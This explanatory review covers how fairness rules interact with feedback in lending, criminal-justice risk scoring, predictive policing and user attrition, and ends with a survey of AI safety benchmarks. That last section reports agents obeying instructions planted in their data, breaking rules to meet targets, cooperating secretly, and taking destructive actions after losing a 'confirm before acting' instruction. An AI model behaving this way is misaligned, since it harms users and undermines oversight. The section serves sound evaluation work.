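Zhang and colleagues prove that when groups would become equal without intervention, both fairness rules preserve that equality if qualified people score alike across groups and unqualified people do too. Otherwise, both rules break it. The researchers expect scores to differ between groups in practice. They also note that equality without intervention requires rather special conditions, so a regulator is more likely to start from an existing gap.

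One such gap comes from a biased test. Suppose both groups respond to decisions in the same way and their qualified members score alike, but unqualified people in group B score lower than unqualified people in group A. Fewer unqualified people in B then get a loan by luck, so under the leg-up effect fewer of them improve. If repaid loans are profitable enough, equality of opportunity always narrows this gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or puts group A behind. In nine numerical cases, the gaps ranged from 0.2 to 26 points without a fairness rule. Demographic parity reduced all of them to less than 0.2 points, and put group A behind in five cases, by at most 0.06 points.

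### Simulations with credit and criminal justice data

Zhang and colleagues also ran their model on the American credit-score data that Liu and colleagues had used. At the start, 34% of Black and 76% of white borrowers were qualified. The data don't record how people responded to being accepted or refused, so Zhang and colleagues tried a range of response probabilities, all of the leg-up kind.

When both groups responded alike to lending decisions, demographic parity generally brought them to nearly equal repayment rates. Under equality of opportunity, the groups could become equal if qualified people usually stayed qualified after a refusal. If they seldom did, the gap grew as loans became better at helping unqualified people. When Black borrowers were less likely than white borrowers to stay or become qualified, the gap widened.

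Demographic parity does much better here than in the one-step simulation, where it lowered Black borrowers' average score, mainly because the two simulations make different assumptions about unqualified borrowers who receive loans. In the one-step model, such a borrower usually defaults and loses points. Under the leg-up effect, the same borrower is at least as likely to become qualified as if the bank had refused the loan, so over-lending cannot hurt the group. The two simulations therefore do not contradict each other, and neither shows which assumption fits real borrowers.

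Another simulation used data on 5,278 people from COMPAS, an American tool that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Here the "qualification rate" is the reoffending rate, and "acceptance" means incarceration. The initial reoffending rates were 52.3% for Black defendants and 39.1% for white defendants, but to study long-run behaviour Zhang and colleagues treated the population as a whole and applied no fairness rule. They tried different assumptions about how incarceration affects later offending. When they assumed it reduced reoffending, the reoffending rate oscillated instead of stabilising in 29% of the settings they tried. A higher threshold for incarceration lowered this share to 12%, and a lower threshold raised it to 36%. When they assumed incarceration increased reoffending, the rate did not oscillate in any setting.

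The cycle arises because the decision-maker overcorrects. When the reoffending rate is high, the decision-maker incarcerates many people, which lowers the rate. It then incarcerates fewer, and the rate rises again. The lending example also cycles if acceptance reduces motivation enough. For example, the four probabilities for a group might be 0.3 (qualified, accepted), 0.9 (qualified, refused), 0.1 (unqualified, accepted) and 0.7 (unqualified, refused). With no fairness rule, the group ends up alternating between 67% and 33% qualified. An auditor who measured the group once would find one of these figures and have no sign that it would change to the other in the next round.

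### Equality at a lower level

Even a rule that makes groups equal may leave both worse off. Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2018), in *From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality*, study demographic parity in a simpler setting, where an institution knows exactly who is qualified and both groups respond to its decisions in the same way. The groups differ only in their starting rates of qualification.

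Suppose 70% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. The institution can equalise acceptance rates by accepting 40% of each group, which means turning away three in seven of A's qualified members. Mouzannar and colleagues call this under-acceptance. It can also accept 70% of each group, including half of B's unqualified members, which they call over-acceptance. An institution that maximises its immediate gain compares the gain it would miss by rejecting qualified members of A with the loss from accepting unqualified members of B. If A makes up 80% of the population and the institution gains 1 unit from each qualified person it accepts, it over-accepts when it loses less than 4 units on each unqualified person, and under-accepts when it loses more.

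The long-run results can be very different. In a hypothetical example, a group's qualification rate drifts towards 80% if the institution accepts more than half of its members, and towards 30% if it accepts fewer. With no fairness rule, group A ends at 80% and group B at 30%. Under-acceptance puts both groups' acceptance rates below half, so both end at 30%, while over-acceptance puts both rates above half, so both end at 80%.

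Mouzannar and colleagues prove a general version, assuming that qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified. Under-acceptance then leads to equality from almost any starting point, but the resulting population is never better qualified than it would have been without the rule. Over-acceptance may not produce equality, but if it does, the population is at least as well qualified as it would have been without the rule, and the institution benefits too. Both policies satisfy demographic parity exactly, so an audit of acceptance rates cannot distinguish them.

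### A temporary rule

When a group can settle at more than one level, a temporary rule may be enough to move it from one level to another. In the invented case above, once over-acceptance has raised group B past 50%, the institution could drop the rule and B would still rise to 80%.

Lily Hu and Yiling Chen applied a similar idea to jobs in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (2018). In their model, workers choose whether to invest in becoming qualified, and employers judge them by an imperfect signal. As Gohar and colleagues summarise it, workers start in a temporary market, where employers must hire from both groups at equal rates, and then enter a permanent market, where reputation matters. The hiring rule is meant to produce a lasting equilibrium in the permanent market. According to Mouzannar and colleagues, the model assumes that the groups start out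 equal and that inequality comes from employers' stereotypes about them.

A temporary rule works if the groups differ only in where they started, but a lasting difference in how they respond to decisions may require a lasting rule or direct support. In the earlier leg-up example, group B responds less well to every decision, and fairness rules raise its qualification rate only to 40% or 47%, both below the bank's break-even point of 50%. If the rule lapsed, the bank would stop lending to B's middle scorers and the group's qualification rate would fall back to 20%.

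### Equal rates each year, unequal totals

Repeated decisions also complicate the measurement of fairness. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, describes a simulation study by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues that extends the lending model to many rounds. They found that a bank can satisfy equality of opportunity in every round and still violate it over the whole period. An invented case with two years of lending shows how:

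| Qualified applicants who got a loan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Group 2 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 66 of 120 (55%) |

The bank treats the groups equally in each year, but most of group 2's qualified applicants apply in the stricter year. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subset of the data disappears when the subsets are combined.

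Averaging the yearly results would hide the problem, since each group's average is 65%. One remedy, which Gohar and colleagues attribute to Xu and colleagues (2023), is to divide the total number of accepted qualified applicants over the whole period by the total number of qualified applicants. This gives the 75% and 55% in the last column.

Which figure matters depends on why the groups applied at different times. If the timing was a coincidence, group 2 was unlucky, and the bank could reasonably say that it treated everyone who applied in a given year alike. If the bank's earlier decisions left fewer qualified people in group 2 by the second year, the combined figure reflects a harm that the yearly figures do not.

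### Chance and group affinity

So far the groups have differed from the start, in their qualifications, scores or responses. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) ask whether inequality can arise between identical groups when every decision is fair. In their model, a college has places for a fixed share of the population, admits "high-type" people first and accepts each type at the same rate in both groups. A person who attends becomes or remains a high type with probability p. Without college, high types usually lose that status and low types never gain it. The population then reproduces itself and the process repeats.

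On average the groups converge. When the college has places for 30% of the population and p = 0.9, both settle at 27% high types. But chance keeps creating gaps between them, especially in small populations. When the college had places for only 10% and each group had about 10 members, the largest gap over 100 generations was close to the maximum possible, with nearly all high types in one group. With about 100 members per group, it was still around half the maximum. In large populations such gaps almost vanish, so chance alone matters more for a small fellowship or promotions within a firm than for university admissions.

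Gaps also last longer when college is more valuable. With places for 30% of the population, the model's equations imply that an average gap halves in about five generations if p = 0.9 and in nearly 50 if p = 0.99. When college almost guarantees success, any lead a group gained by luck also lasts.

The gap becomes permanent once a small group advantage enters the model. Suppose that people who miss college gain a slightly better chance of becoming high types if their group is currently ahead, for example because successful members help others find jobs. Pokharel and colleagues call this an affinity advantage. If it adds just 3 percentage points, with p = 0.9, places for 30% and no chance of keeping high status without college otherwise, the leading group settles at about 35% high types and the other at about 20%. Above a certain level the trailing group ends up with no high types at all:

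Threshold = 2c(1 − p) / (1 − 2c)

Here c is the share of the population for which the college has places. With the same numbers, the threshold is 15 percentage points.

To check that this result did not depend on having only two types, Pokharel and colleagues simulated two groups of 500 people with continuous abilities over 500 generations. With no affinity advantage, each group received about half of the college places. A small average boost, equal to 6% of the initial standard deviation in ability, gave the leading group about 60% of places, and boosts of at least 24% often gave it over 70%. Adding places weakened the effect but did not remove it.

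This result is a problem for any plan to enforce fairness until groups are equal and then stop. Hu and Chen's approach relies on equality sustaining itself once groups reach it. With an affinity advantage, equal groups will eventually separate by chance, and the gap will then persist even though the college selects fairly in every round.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

Feedback can also help fairness. In a credit simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, some fairer lending policies did better after deployment. They explain this with a theorem whose central condition is that accepting an applicant at the bank's break-even point leaves the bank, on average, with an applicant who costs it less next time than refusing would.

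Suppose a bank earns 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It expects to break even on a first loan to an applicant with a five-in-six chance of repaying. If repaying raises the applicant's chance to 90%, a second loan has an expected profit of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 units. If the applicant defaults, the bank refuses the second loan. Accepting the applicant now therefore adds 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33 units of expected profit later. Based on old data, the bank is indifferent to such applicants, so even a slight preference for fairness makes it accept them.

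The theorem measures fairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group, so improving fairness never requires the bank to reject more people in the other group. If fairness instead means equal rejection rates, the bank's gain on the disadvantaged group must also exceed its loss on the advantaged one, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other after deployment.

The size of the effect depends on how much borrowers' scores rise when they repay. When Valdrighi and colleagues halved the usual gain from 75 to 37.5 points, only policies with a fairness weight below about 0.09 were worse than some fairer alternative, compared with 0.19 at the usual gain. The theorem covers only one round of feedback, and "better for both" refers to rejection rates. Borrowers' average scores improve only if the condition on break-even points given earlier also holds.

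Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, reach a similar conclusion for many rounds. They require a lender to keep the groups' average scores within a set distance of each other, and measure what share of its maximum profit the lender gives up as a result. In a single round, this share can approach 100%, even when the groups' score distributions are almost identical. Over many rounds, it can fall close to zero if the lender invests in everyone whose score a loan is expected to raise, including people who are unprofitable at first. In a simulation of a million synthetic borrowers over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap and earned more than the three alternatives.

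The theorems depend heavily on their assumptions. Scores have a maximum, so the gap between improving borrowers closes as they reach it. In the version where each loan immediately changes a borrower's score, Jabbari and Wang also assume that the people the lender invests in almost never default. The lender does not invest in anyone a loan would be expected to harm, and the guarantee holds only if the permitted gap is wide enough to allow for these people. A lender would also have to survive the early losses.

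### Evidence from the field

Most results in this literature are theorems or simulations that start from static data. Zhang and colleagues say they simulated people's responses because they lacked datasets that follow a population over time. The credit scores and arrest records are real, but the changes after each decision are assumed, and the conclusions can be very sensitive to those assumptions. These studies therefore provide strong evidence of what fairness rules can do over time, but only weak evidence of how often they do it.

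The field studies that these papers cite mostly support individual links in the models. Zhang and colleagues cite research on group lending in Burkina Faso that found training and leadership within borrowing groups could improve repayment. This fits the leg-up effect, although the research is more about support for borrowers than about the loan itself. As examples of affinity, Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence that Black Americans have access to smaller job networks and that American universities hire most of their faculty from a few elite institutions.

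Mouzannar and colleagues give a real example of two groups converging over a long period. In 1967, 13% of American men aged 25 and over and 8% of women had a bachelor's degree. By 2015, the figures were 32% and 33%. One explanation is Title IX, a 1972 law against discrimination in education, and the removal of quotas that had kept women out. But much else changed over those five decades, and the law did not require colleges to admit men and women at equal rates.

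In 2004 Richard Sander argued that admitting students with weaker qualifications to American law schools through affirmative action could reduce the number who eventually succeed, an idea known as the mismatch hypothesis. Daniel Ho replied that affirmative action does not cause Black students to fail the bar exam. Under Mouzannar and colleagues' model, either could be right, depending on whether over-acceptance brings the groups to equality, so the model cannot settle the dispute without data on how students respond.

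Predicting the effect of a fairness rule on a real population would require estimating all four response probabilities for each group. Zhang and colleagues say these can be extremely hard to measure. Two of the four describe people the bank refused, and its repayment records contain nothing about whether they would have repaid.

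## When decisions determine which data are collected

A bank's repayment records leave out everyone it refused. This makes response probabilities hard to estimate, and it also means that later decisions and audits rely on data that earlier decisions selected. In models of qualification rates, feedback occurs because a decision changes the people it concerns, but it can also occur when a decision changes only what the decision-maker learns about them.

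### Patrols that follow their own records

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to decide where to send officers. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) separates discovered incidents, which officers find on patrol, from reported incidents, which residents bring to the police. Only discovered incidents depend on where the officers are, so the paper's basic model starts with those alone.

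The model is an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and each day has three steps:

1. The police draw a ball at random and send an officer to the matching area.
2. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
3. The police put the ball back and, if the officer found a crime, add another of the same colour.

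Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10% and the urn starts with one ball for each. By chance the officer goes to area A and finds a crime. The urn now holds two A balls and one B ball, so the officer has a two-in-three chance of going to A the next day. The urn stays the same on days when the officer finds no crime. After the officer finds another crime in A, the urn holds three A balls and one B ball, and the officer has a three-in-four chance of going to A, although both areas have the same crime rate.

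Ensign and colleagues want patrols to be proportional to crime, which here means 50% each. They use a known result about urns to show that A's long-run share is instead a random draw from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting counts. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A longer starting record reduces the randomness but does not correct an imbalance in that record. With 600 recorded crimes in A and 400 in B, A's share would settle within about 3 percentage points of 60% in 19 cases out of 20. An auditor who compared patrols with recorded crime would find that they matched.

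If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, B should get 52.4% of patrols (11/21), but its share tends towards 100%. The table follows the expected numbers if the police start with 100 recorded crimes in each area and send out 1,000 patrols a year:

| Year | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B | B's share of all records |
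|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 492 | 508 | 49 | 56 | 51.4% |
| 3 | 486 | 514 | 49 | 57 | 51.9% |
| 4 | 481 | 519 | 48 | 57 | 52.3% |
| 5 | 477 | 523 | 48 | 58 | 52.7% |

B's share passes the correct figure in the fifth year and keeps rising, because the extra patrols in B find more crimes there. But the limit the theorem describes is very distant, and at this pace B would need more than 130 years to reach even 60%. The loop runs faster if the police discard old records. If they deleted records at random to keep the total at 200, B would reach 60% in about 8 years and 90% in about 44.

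Ensign and colleagues let old records decay in their simulations because PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other American cities have used, relies on a limited window of recent data. The simulations started with counts from the two areas of Oakland, California, that had the most recorded incidents, 609 in the first and 379 in the second. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols. When the simulated police used only the incidents that patrols discovered, they ended up sending every patrol to that area.

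The loop is less regular when crime shifts between neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) used real crime data from Baltimore and found that bias grew in most scenarios, unless a change in the pattern of crime drew the police to other neighbourhoods. The bias could subside for a time and then intensify again, so an audit done while it was low could miss it.

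### Residents' reports and a correction

Residents can report crimes in places where no officer goes. Suppose they do so at the true crime rates, and the police give reported and discovered incidents equal weight. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, B's share settles at about 53.6%, close to the correct 52.4%. If discovered incidents carry nine-tenths of the weight, it settles at about 62%.

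Reports keep adding to A's record however few patrols it gets, so its share never falls to zero. But the police also add the incidents they discover, mostly in the area with more patrols, so B's share stays too high unless they ignore discovered incidents altogether. For the two Oakland areas, the model's equation gives the first about 60% of patrols, when the correct share is 56.7%. Even this result assumes that reports follow true crime rates, but Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

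One correction is to discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols sent to the area where it was found. Suppose the police send 900 patrols to area A and 100 to area B, and both areas have a crime rate of 10%. The officers find 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The police then keep a tenth of the crimes from A and nine-tenths of those from B, which adds 9 crimes to each area's record.

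In general, let p be A's share of patrols and let λ_A and λ_B be the crime rates. The chance that a given patrol adds a crime to each record is then:

A: p × λ_A × (1 − p)

B: (1 − p) × λ_B × p

The factor p(1 − p) appears in both, so the records grow in the ratio of the true crime rates, however unevenly the patrols are divided. Survey statisticians get the same effect without discarding data by giving less weight to people they were more likely to sample. In a simulation, Ensign and colleagues also applied their filter to PredPol's input without altering the program. Its predictions remained noisy but then fluctuated around the correct ratio.

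The correction adjusts for where officers go, but not for what they do there. If officers in one area record offences that officers elsewhere overlook, the filtered record still contains that difference.

### Selective labels in lending

Lenders face a similar problem because their repayment data have selective labels, meaning they cover outcomes only for the people the system accepted. A bank can still measure demographic parity by comparing acceptance rates across groups, but to measure equality of opportunity it needs to know which applicants would have repaid, including those it rejected.

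The bank in the opening example lends to 480 of the 800 people in group A who would repay and to 400 of the 500 in group B, so the true rates are 60% and 80%. But of these people, the bank has repayment records only for the 480 and the 400 it accepted, so the rate calculated from those records is 100% in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that an equality-of-opportunity audit restricted to accepted people finds a gap of zero, whatever the true gap is.

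The bank could instead predict which rejected applicants would have repaid, but errors in those predictions can also hide the gap. The bank rejected 320 people in A who would have repaid and 100 in B. If it predicts 220 and 200, it calculates rates of 480 out of 700 (69%) and 400 out of 600 (67%), so the gap appears to be 2 points when it is actually 20. Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion depends on each group's rejection rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its rejected members. The bank can therefore reduce the distortion by predicting better or by rejecting fewer people whose outcomes it cannot predict well.

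Their method trains the predictor on accepted applicants but gives more weight to those who resemble rejected ones, and it penalises lending policies that make accepted and rejected applicants too different. In a lending simulation, they compared it with three existing methods that measured the fairness gap only among accepted applicants. Because that measured gap was always zero, those methods behaved much like a lender interested only in profit, with true gaps of 30 to 41 points. The new method had a gap of 3 points, and a lender with access to every true outcome had a gap of 5.

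This cost the lender money. Each lender started with 1,000 units, and the one using the new method finished with about 1,250. Lenders using methods that measured fairness only among accepted people finished with about 1,630, and the lender with access to every true outcome finished with about 1,160. In a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to equalise qualification rates, the new method left a gap of 12 points against a target of 5. The method with access to the true outcomes did no better.

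The guarantee also requires that anyone the bank might reject has had some chance of acceptance under an earlier policy. In practice, the bank has to lend to some people it expects to default. If a default lowers a borrower's credit score, as it does in the one-step model, some of those borrowers end up with worse credit so that the bank can collect the data.

### Users who leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. A speech recogniser that often misunderstands a particular accent will lose speakers with that accent, and its developer will then have fewer recordings of them for training the next version. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this with one equation for each group:

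Users next round = current users × share who stay + new users

In their simplest version, the share who leave equals the system's error rate for that group. A group therefore stops growing or shrinking when its number of users equals the number of new arrivals divided by the error rate. An invented example shows what this can do to an average. Suppose 1,000 new users join each of two groups every month. One model serves both groups equally, and another serves group 1 much better:

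| | Group 1 users | Group 1 error | Group 2 users | Group 2 error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced model | 5,000 | 20% | 5,000 | 20% | 20% |
| Tilted model | 50,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 50% | 3.8% |

Under the tilted model, group 2's error more than doubles and its share of users drops from half to under 4%. The average error still falls by four-fifths, so a developer who tracked only the average would see a large improvement.

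A developer can produce the tilted model unintentionally. Training usually minimises the average error over current users, so a small chance rise in group 1's share makes the next model fit group 1 slightly better. More of group 2 then leaves, and the following model tilts further. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups began with 1,000 users each and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of retraining, almost no data came from one of the groups. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that an equal start is unstable if improving the fit for one group harms the other enough and users respond strongly enough to errors.

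Hashimoto and colleagues propose training against the worst plausible mix of users instead of the current one. The developer chooses the smallest group share to protect, say 20%, and the training method gives extra weight to the cases with the highest errors. This requires no information about who belongs to which group. In the same simulation, the method kept accuracy at about 80%, whereas on most runs ordinary training rapidly lost accuracy for the smaller group after about 300 rounds. But the method cannot easily distinguish a badly served minority from bad data, and Hashimoto and colleagues consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans.

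They also trained text-autocomplete systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, had online workers copy tweets with them, and asked the workers whether they would keep using the system. They used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user population would change over many rounds. In that simulation, the new method raised the retention rate among users of the minority dialect from 0.7 to 0.85. However, the workers had only stated an intention after a short task.

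Fairness metrics do not necessarily prevent such departures. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) show in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* that a group can keep shrinking under demographic parity or equality of opportunity if the metric does not equalise what makes people stay. If users leave because of errors, for instance, the developer needs to equalise error rates. Developers therefore need to know why people leave in order to choose the right metric, but the people who have left are usually the hardest to ask.

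### Applicants who stop applying

In Eutopia, the lending simulator built by Palit and colleagues, people decide whether to apply before the lender decides whether to accept them. A group's application rate has two parts:

Application rate = base rate + boost from past approvals

A group's base application rate rises with its wealth relative to the population's. Each approval adds a boost that fades over time, while a refusal adds nothing, so a group that the lender keeps refusing applies less. The population has 12,000 men and 12,000 women, whose starting wealth is based on income data and is higher for men.

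The table compares the two lenders described earlier with one that only maximises profit and one that approves everyone. Of the earlier two, one aims at parity in decisions (equality of opportunity) and the other at parity in wealth.

| Lender's aim | Profit (millions) | Final wealth gap | Men's wealth growth ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.5 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Equality of opportunity | 7.4 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
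| Equal wealth | 4.9 | 47 | 1.05 |
| Approve everyone | 1.1 | 3,263 | 10.2 |

The equality-of-opportunity lender approved about 65% of applications from each group, so its decisions looked fair. But over the whole run, men filed 5.8 million applications and women filed 1.5 million, and men received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who received a loan in a given period fell to about 2%, while the share of men rose to 12%.

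The earlier range of 15% to 26% of each group never receiving a loan covers three versions of equality of opportunity. In the version shown in the table, 24% of men and 21% of women never received a loan, so comparing the sexes would not have revealed how many people were left out. Equality of opportunity rewards the lender for approving people who count as creditworthy and gives it no reason to lend to anyone else. Under the equal-wealth rule, only about 1% of each group never received a loan.

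Several of these results depend on the simulator's assumptions that defaults cost borrowers nothing, that wealthier groups apply more often, and that each person's risk of default never changes. Palit and colleagues attribute any growing difference between the groups to the lender's policy, because both groups respond to approvals in the same way. Yet the lender that approved everyone produced the widest wealth gap in the table, which suggests that the men's head start and the application rule account for much of the gap.

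The equal-wealth result also depends on the simulator's settings. In a variant where the lender adjusted the weight on fairness during the run, doubling the feedback strength raised the average final gap from 252 to 1,201, and results varied widely between runs. The simulator is good evidence that approval rates can be equal while access is very unequal, but it doesn't measure how strongly real applicants respond to refusals.

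### Metrics that improve as people leave

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) gives a simple example of a population that changes because some members leave. A platform has 1,000 users, 495 in group 1 and 505 in group 2. In each round, a user in group 1 has a 40% chance of receiving a recommendation and a user in group 2 has a 50% chance. Users who receive none leave, and newcomers replace them in proportion to the current mix. On average, group 1 falls to about 470 users after one round and 420 after three. As group 1 shrinks, the overall share of users who receive a recommendation rises from 45% towards 50%, even though neither group's chance of receiving one has improved.

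Measures of fairness can improve in the same way. In *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulated loan applicants who withdraw when they feel unfairly treated. An applicant who could repay leaves after two refusals in a row, or after one if the bank refuses acquaintances from their own group more often than those from the other group. Applicants whom the bank correctly refuses as likely defaulters leave too. When the bank followed no fairness rule, its measured long-term unfairness was lower than in a version where nobody could leave, because disadvantaged applicants had dropped out. Dankloff and colleagues call this survivorship bias.

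Even a measure of withdrawal can mislead, because the gap between groups can shrink while the disadvantaged group falls further behind in relative terms. With no fairness rule, the gap in retention rates shrank from 26.6 points at the second step to 14 at the fifth, while overall retention fell from 70.5% to 15%. If the groups were equal in size, about 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other remained at the second step, and about 8% and 22% at the fifth. The disadvantaged group's retention rate would then have fallen from about two-thirds of the other group's to just over a third. Demographic parity reduced the gap in retention but reversed its direction, and it produced the highest long-term unfairness of the rules tested. These results come from five steps of synthetic data, with the reasons for leaving written into the model.

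Any average over current users can improve either because the system serves people better or because the people it fails are no longer counted. An auditor can distinguish these causes by reporting how many members of each group remain and by keeping the original population's weights. In the earlier example with two groups of users, the average error among current users fell from 20% to 3.8%, but it rose to 26% when the groups were weighted equally, as they were at the start. The same problem affects records that rely on people coming forward, including incident reports about AI systems.

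## What AI safety benchmarks measure and what selecting on them does

A safety benchmark doesn't lose data when users leave, because it tests every model on the same prompts no matter who uses the model. But a fixed set of prompts covers only what its designers thought to include, and the scores can become a less reliable measure of safety once developers use them to choose models.

### What 210 benchmarks cover

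Yu and colleagues searched machine-learning, language-processing and fairness publications for papers that introduce a benchmark and mention a term such as "safety", "bias" or "privacy". They then read the papers in batches. After 160 benchmarks, new batches stopped showing new patterns, and they ended at 210. One researcher classified each benchmark and another checked the result, although they regard the exact counts as indicative. They sorted the benchmarks by how well people understand the risks being tested and whether safety testers are looking for them:

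| Category | What the benchmark tests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks, with prompts written in advance | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Expected risks, with a search for new forms of them | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems that other fields have documented but safety tests usually overlook | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody anticipated | 2 |

The first category makes up 81% of the total. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The two benchmarks in the last category suggest that testers can look for surprises. One used language models to write the test questions, and the other let several models interact and found that they tended to follow one another.

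Yu and colleagues also found that 166 of the benchmarks (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. A pass rate counts a rude joke and a usable poison recipe as the same failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they use. Of the full set, 186 use fixed data and 143 test single replies in isolation. These limits do not show that the results are wrong. A fixed test can measure a known risk accurately even if it reveals nothing about unknown ones.

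### Weighting failures by how often requests occur

A pass rate also ignores how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues propose a simple adjustment:

Estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of all requests that are of this kind

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, using refusal rates from a 2024 benchmark and request shares from WildChat, a collection of about a million real user queries. The table converts their results into harmful answers per 100,000 requests and adds the values that the formula gives.

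| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of requests | As printed | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,150 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 120 | 901 |

The printed values for violence and sexual content do not follow from the formula. The paper's appendix reverses the main table's refusal rates, giving 80.6% for sexual content and 84.8% for violence. Those rates produce 1,150 harmful answers for sexual content and 120 for violence, so the main table appears to have swapped the two results. It shows about ten times as many harmful answers for violence as for sexual content. Under the formula, sexual content produces more harmful answers with either pair of rates, about ten times as many with the appendix's rates and six times as many with the main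 table's.

The adjustment multiplies every model's failure rate in a category by the same number, so it can change the order of the models only when categories are combined. By the appendix's figures, Claude 3 Opus refuses an average of 85% of harmful requests across these four categories, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models refuses 83%. After weighting, Opus gives about 20 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and Llama about 14, because Llama refuses more of the sexual requests, which are by far the most common. If the main table's labels are right instead of the appendix's, Opus stays narrowly ahead, with 13 harmful answers per 1,000 requests to Llama's 14.

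Potential harm also depends on the number of users. In a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, Yu and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave inadequate replies about suicide attempts 12.5% of the time. They estimated that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times as large, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT than Claude.

Such weighting still leaves out feedback, because it holds the share of each kind of request constant. A model that refuses fewer sexual requests might attract more of them.

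### Tests for AI agents

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between 2023 and early 2026. In 34 of them, the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with a structured set of tools. Four run real tools inside isolated containers, one has a language model imitate the tools, and one uses live websites and services.

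The researchers also ran twelve models on four of these benchmarks to see whether they would rank the models alike. Three of the tests show how much the results can differ. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores are less safe:

| | AgentHarm: carries out harmful requests | AgentDojo: obeys instructions planted in its data | ODCV-Bench: breaks rules to meet a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
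| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

A developer choosing by AgentDojo would rank Grok 4.20 first of the twelve models, but it ranks last on the other two tests. Overall agreement between the four rankings was 0.10, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). That figure is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because ten of the twelve models scored zero on the fourth test, InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. The reversals in the table are stronger evidence because they are much too large to be sampling error.

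Safety tests can rank models differently without any test being faulty, because they measure different weaknesses. An agent may refuse a user's harmful request and still obey a command hidden in an email. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reached the same view after finding that three agent benchmarks ranked 18 models differently. The paper also shows that a small sample can mislead. Among its first seven models, those that did better on one safety test tended to do worse on another (a correlation of −0.64), but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. *DeepSight* (2026) compared 14 models and found that none came first on more than two dimensions of risk.

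### Tests with many turns, tools or agents

Many agent benchmarks test more than a single prompt and reply. OpenAgentSafety has 356 multi-turn tasks in which the agent uses a browser, a messaging system and a command line. AgentLAB runs multi-step attacks, including some that plant false content in the agent's memory. Nine of the 40 benchmarks that Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued put several agents together. In one of these nine, Colosseum, agents allocate hospital resources or schedule meetings while testers look for secret cooperation. Other safety tests, such as GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, search for new attacks instead of reusing a fixed list.

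Agent tests of this kind include feedback within a run, since an agent that deletes a file in step 2 has to work without it in step 10. But each run usually starts from conditions the designers set, so it leaves out any effects that months of use would have had on the agent's memory, its users or the other systems around it.

Li, Fung and colleagues found no benchmark that systematically measures how safety changes over extended interaction, and they recommend testing each agent over at least ten sessions. They also note that when an agent's working memory fills up, it may summarise earlier messages and lose an instruction such as "confirm before acting". This has already led to destructive actions in real use, but no benchmark in the catalogue tests for it.

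### How developers deal with ageing tests

Benchmarks can also become outdated. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, and only one regularly updated theirs. This developer gave each dataset an estimated expiry date because they considered a prompt reliable only until its author shares it. The other four had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to. They cited cost and a lack of incentives, and one had dropped planned improvements after hearing nothing about whether anyone used the benchmark.

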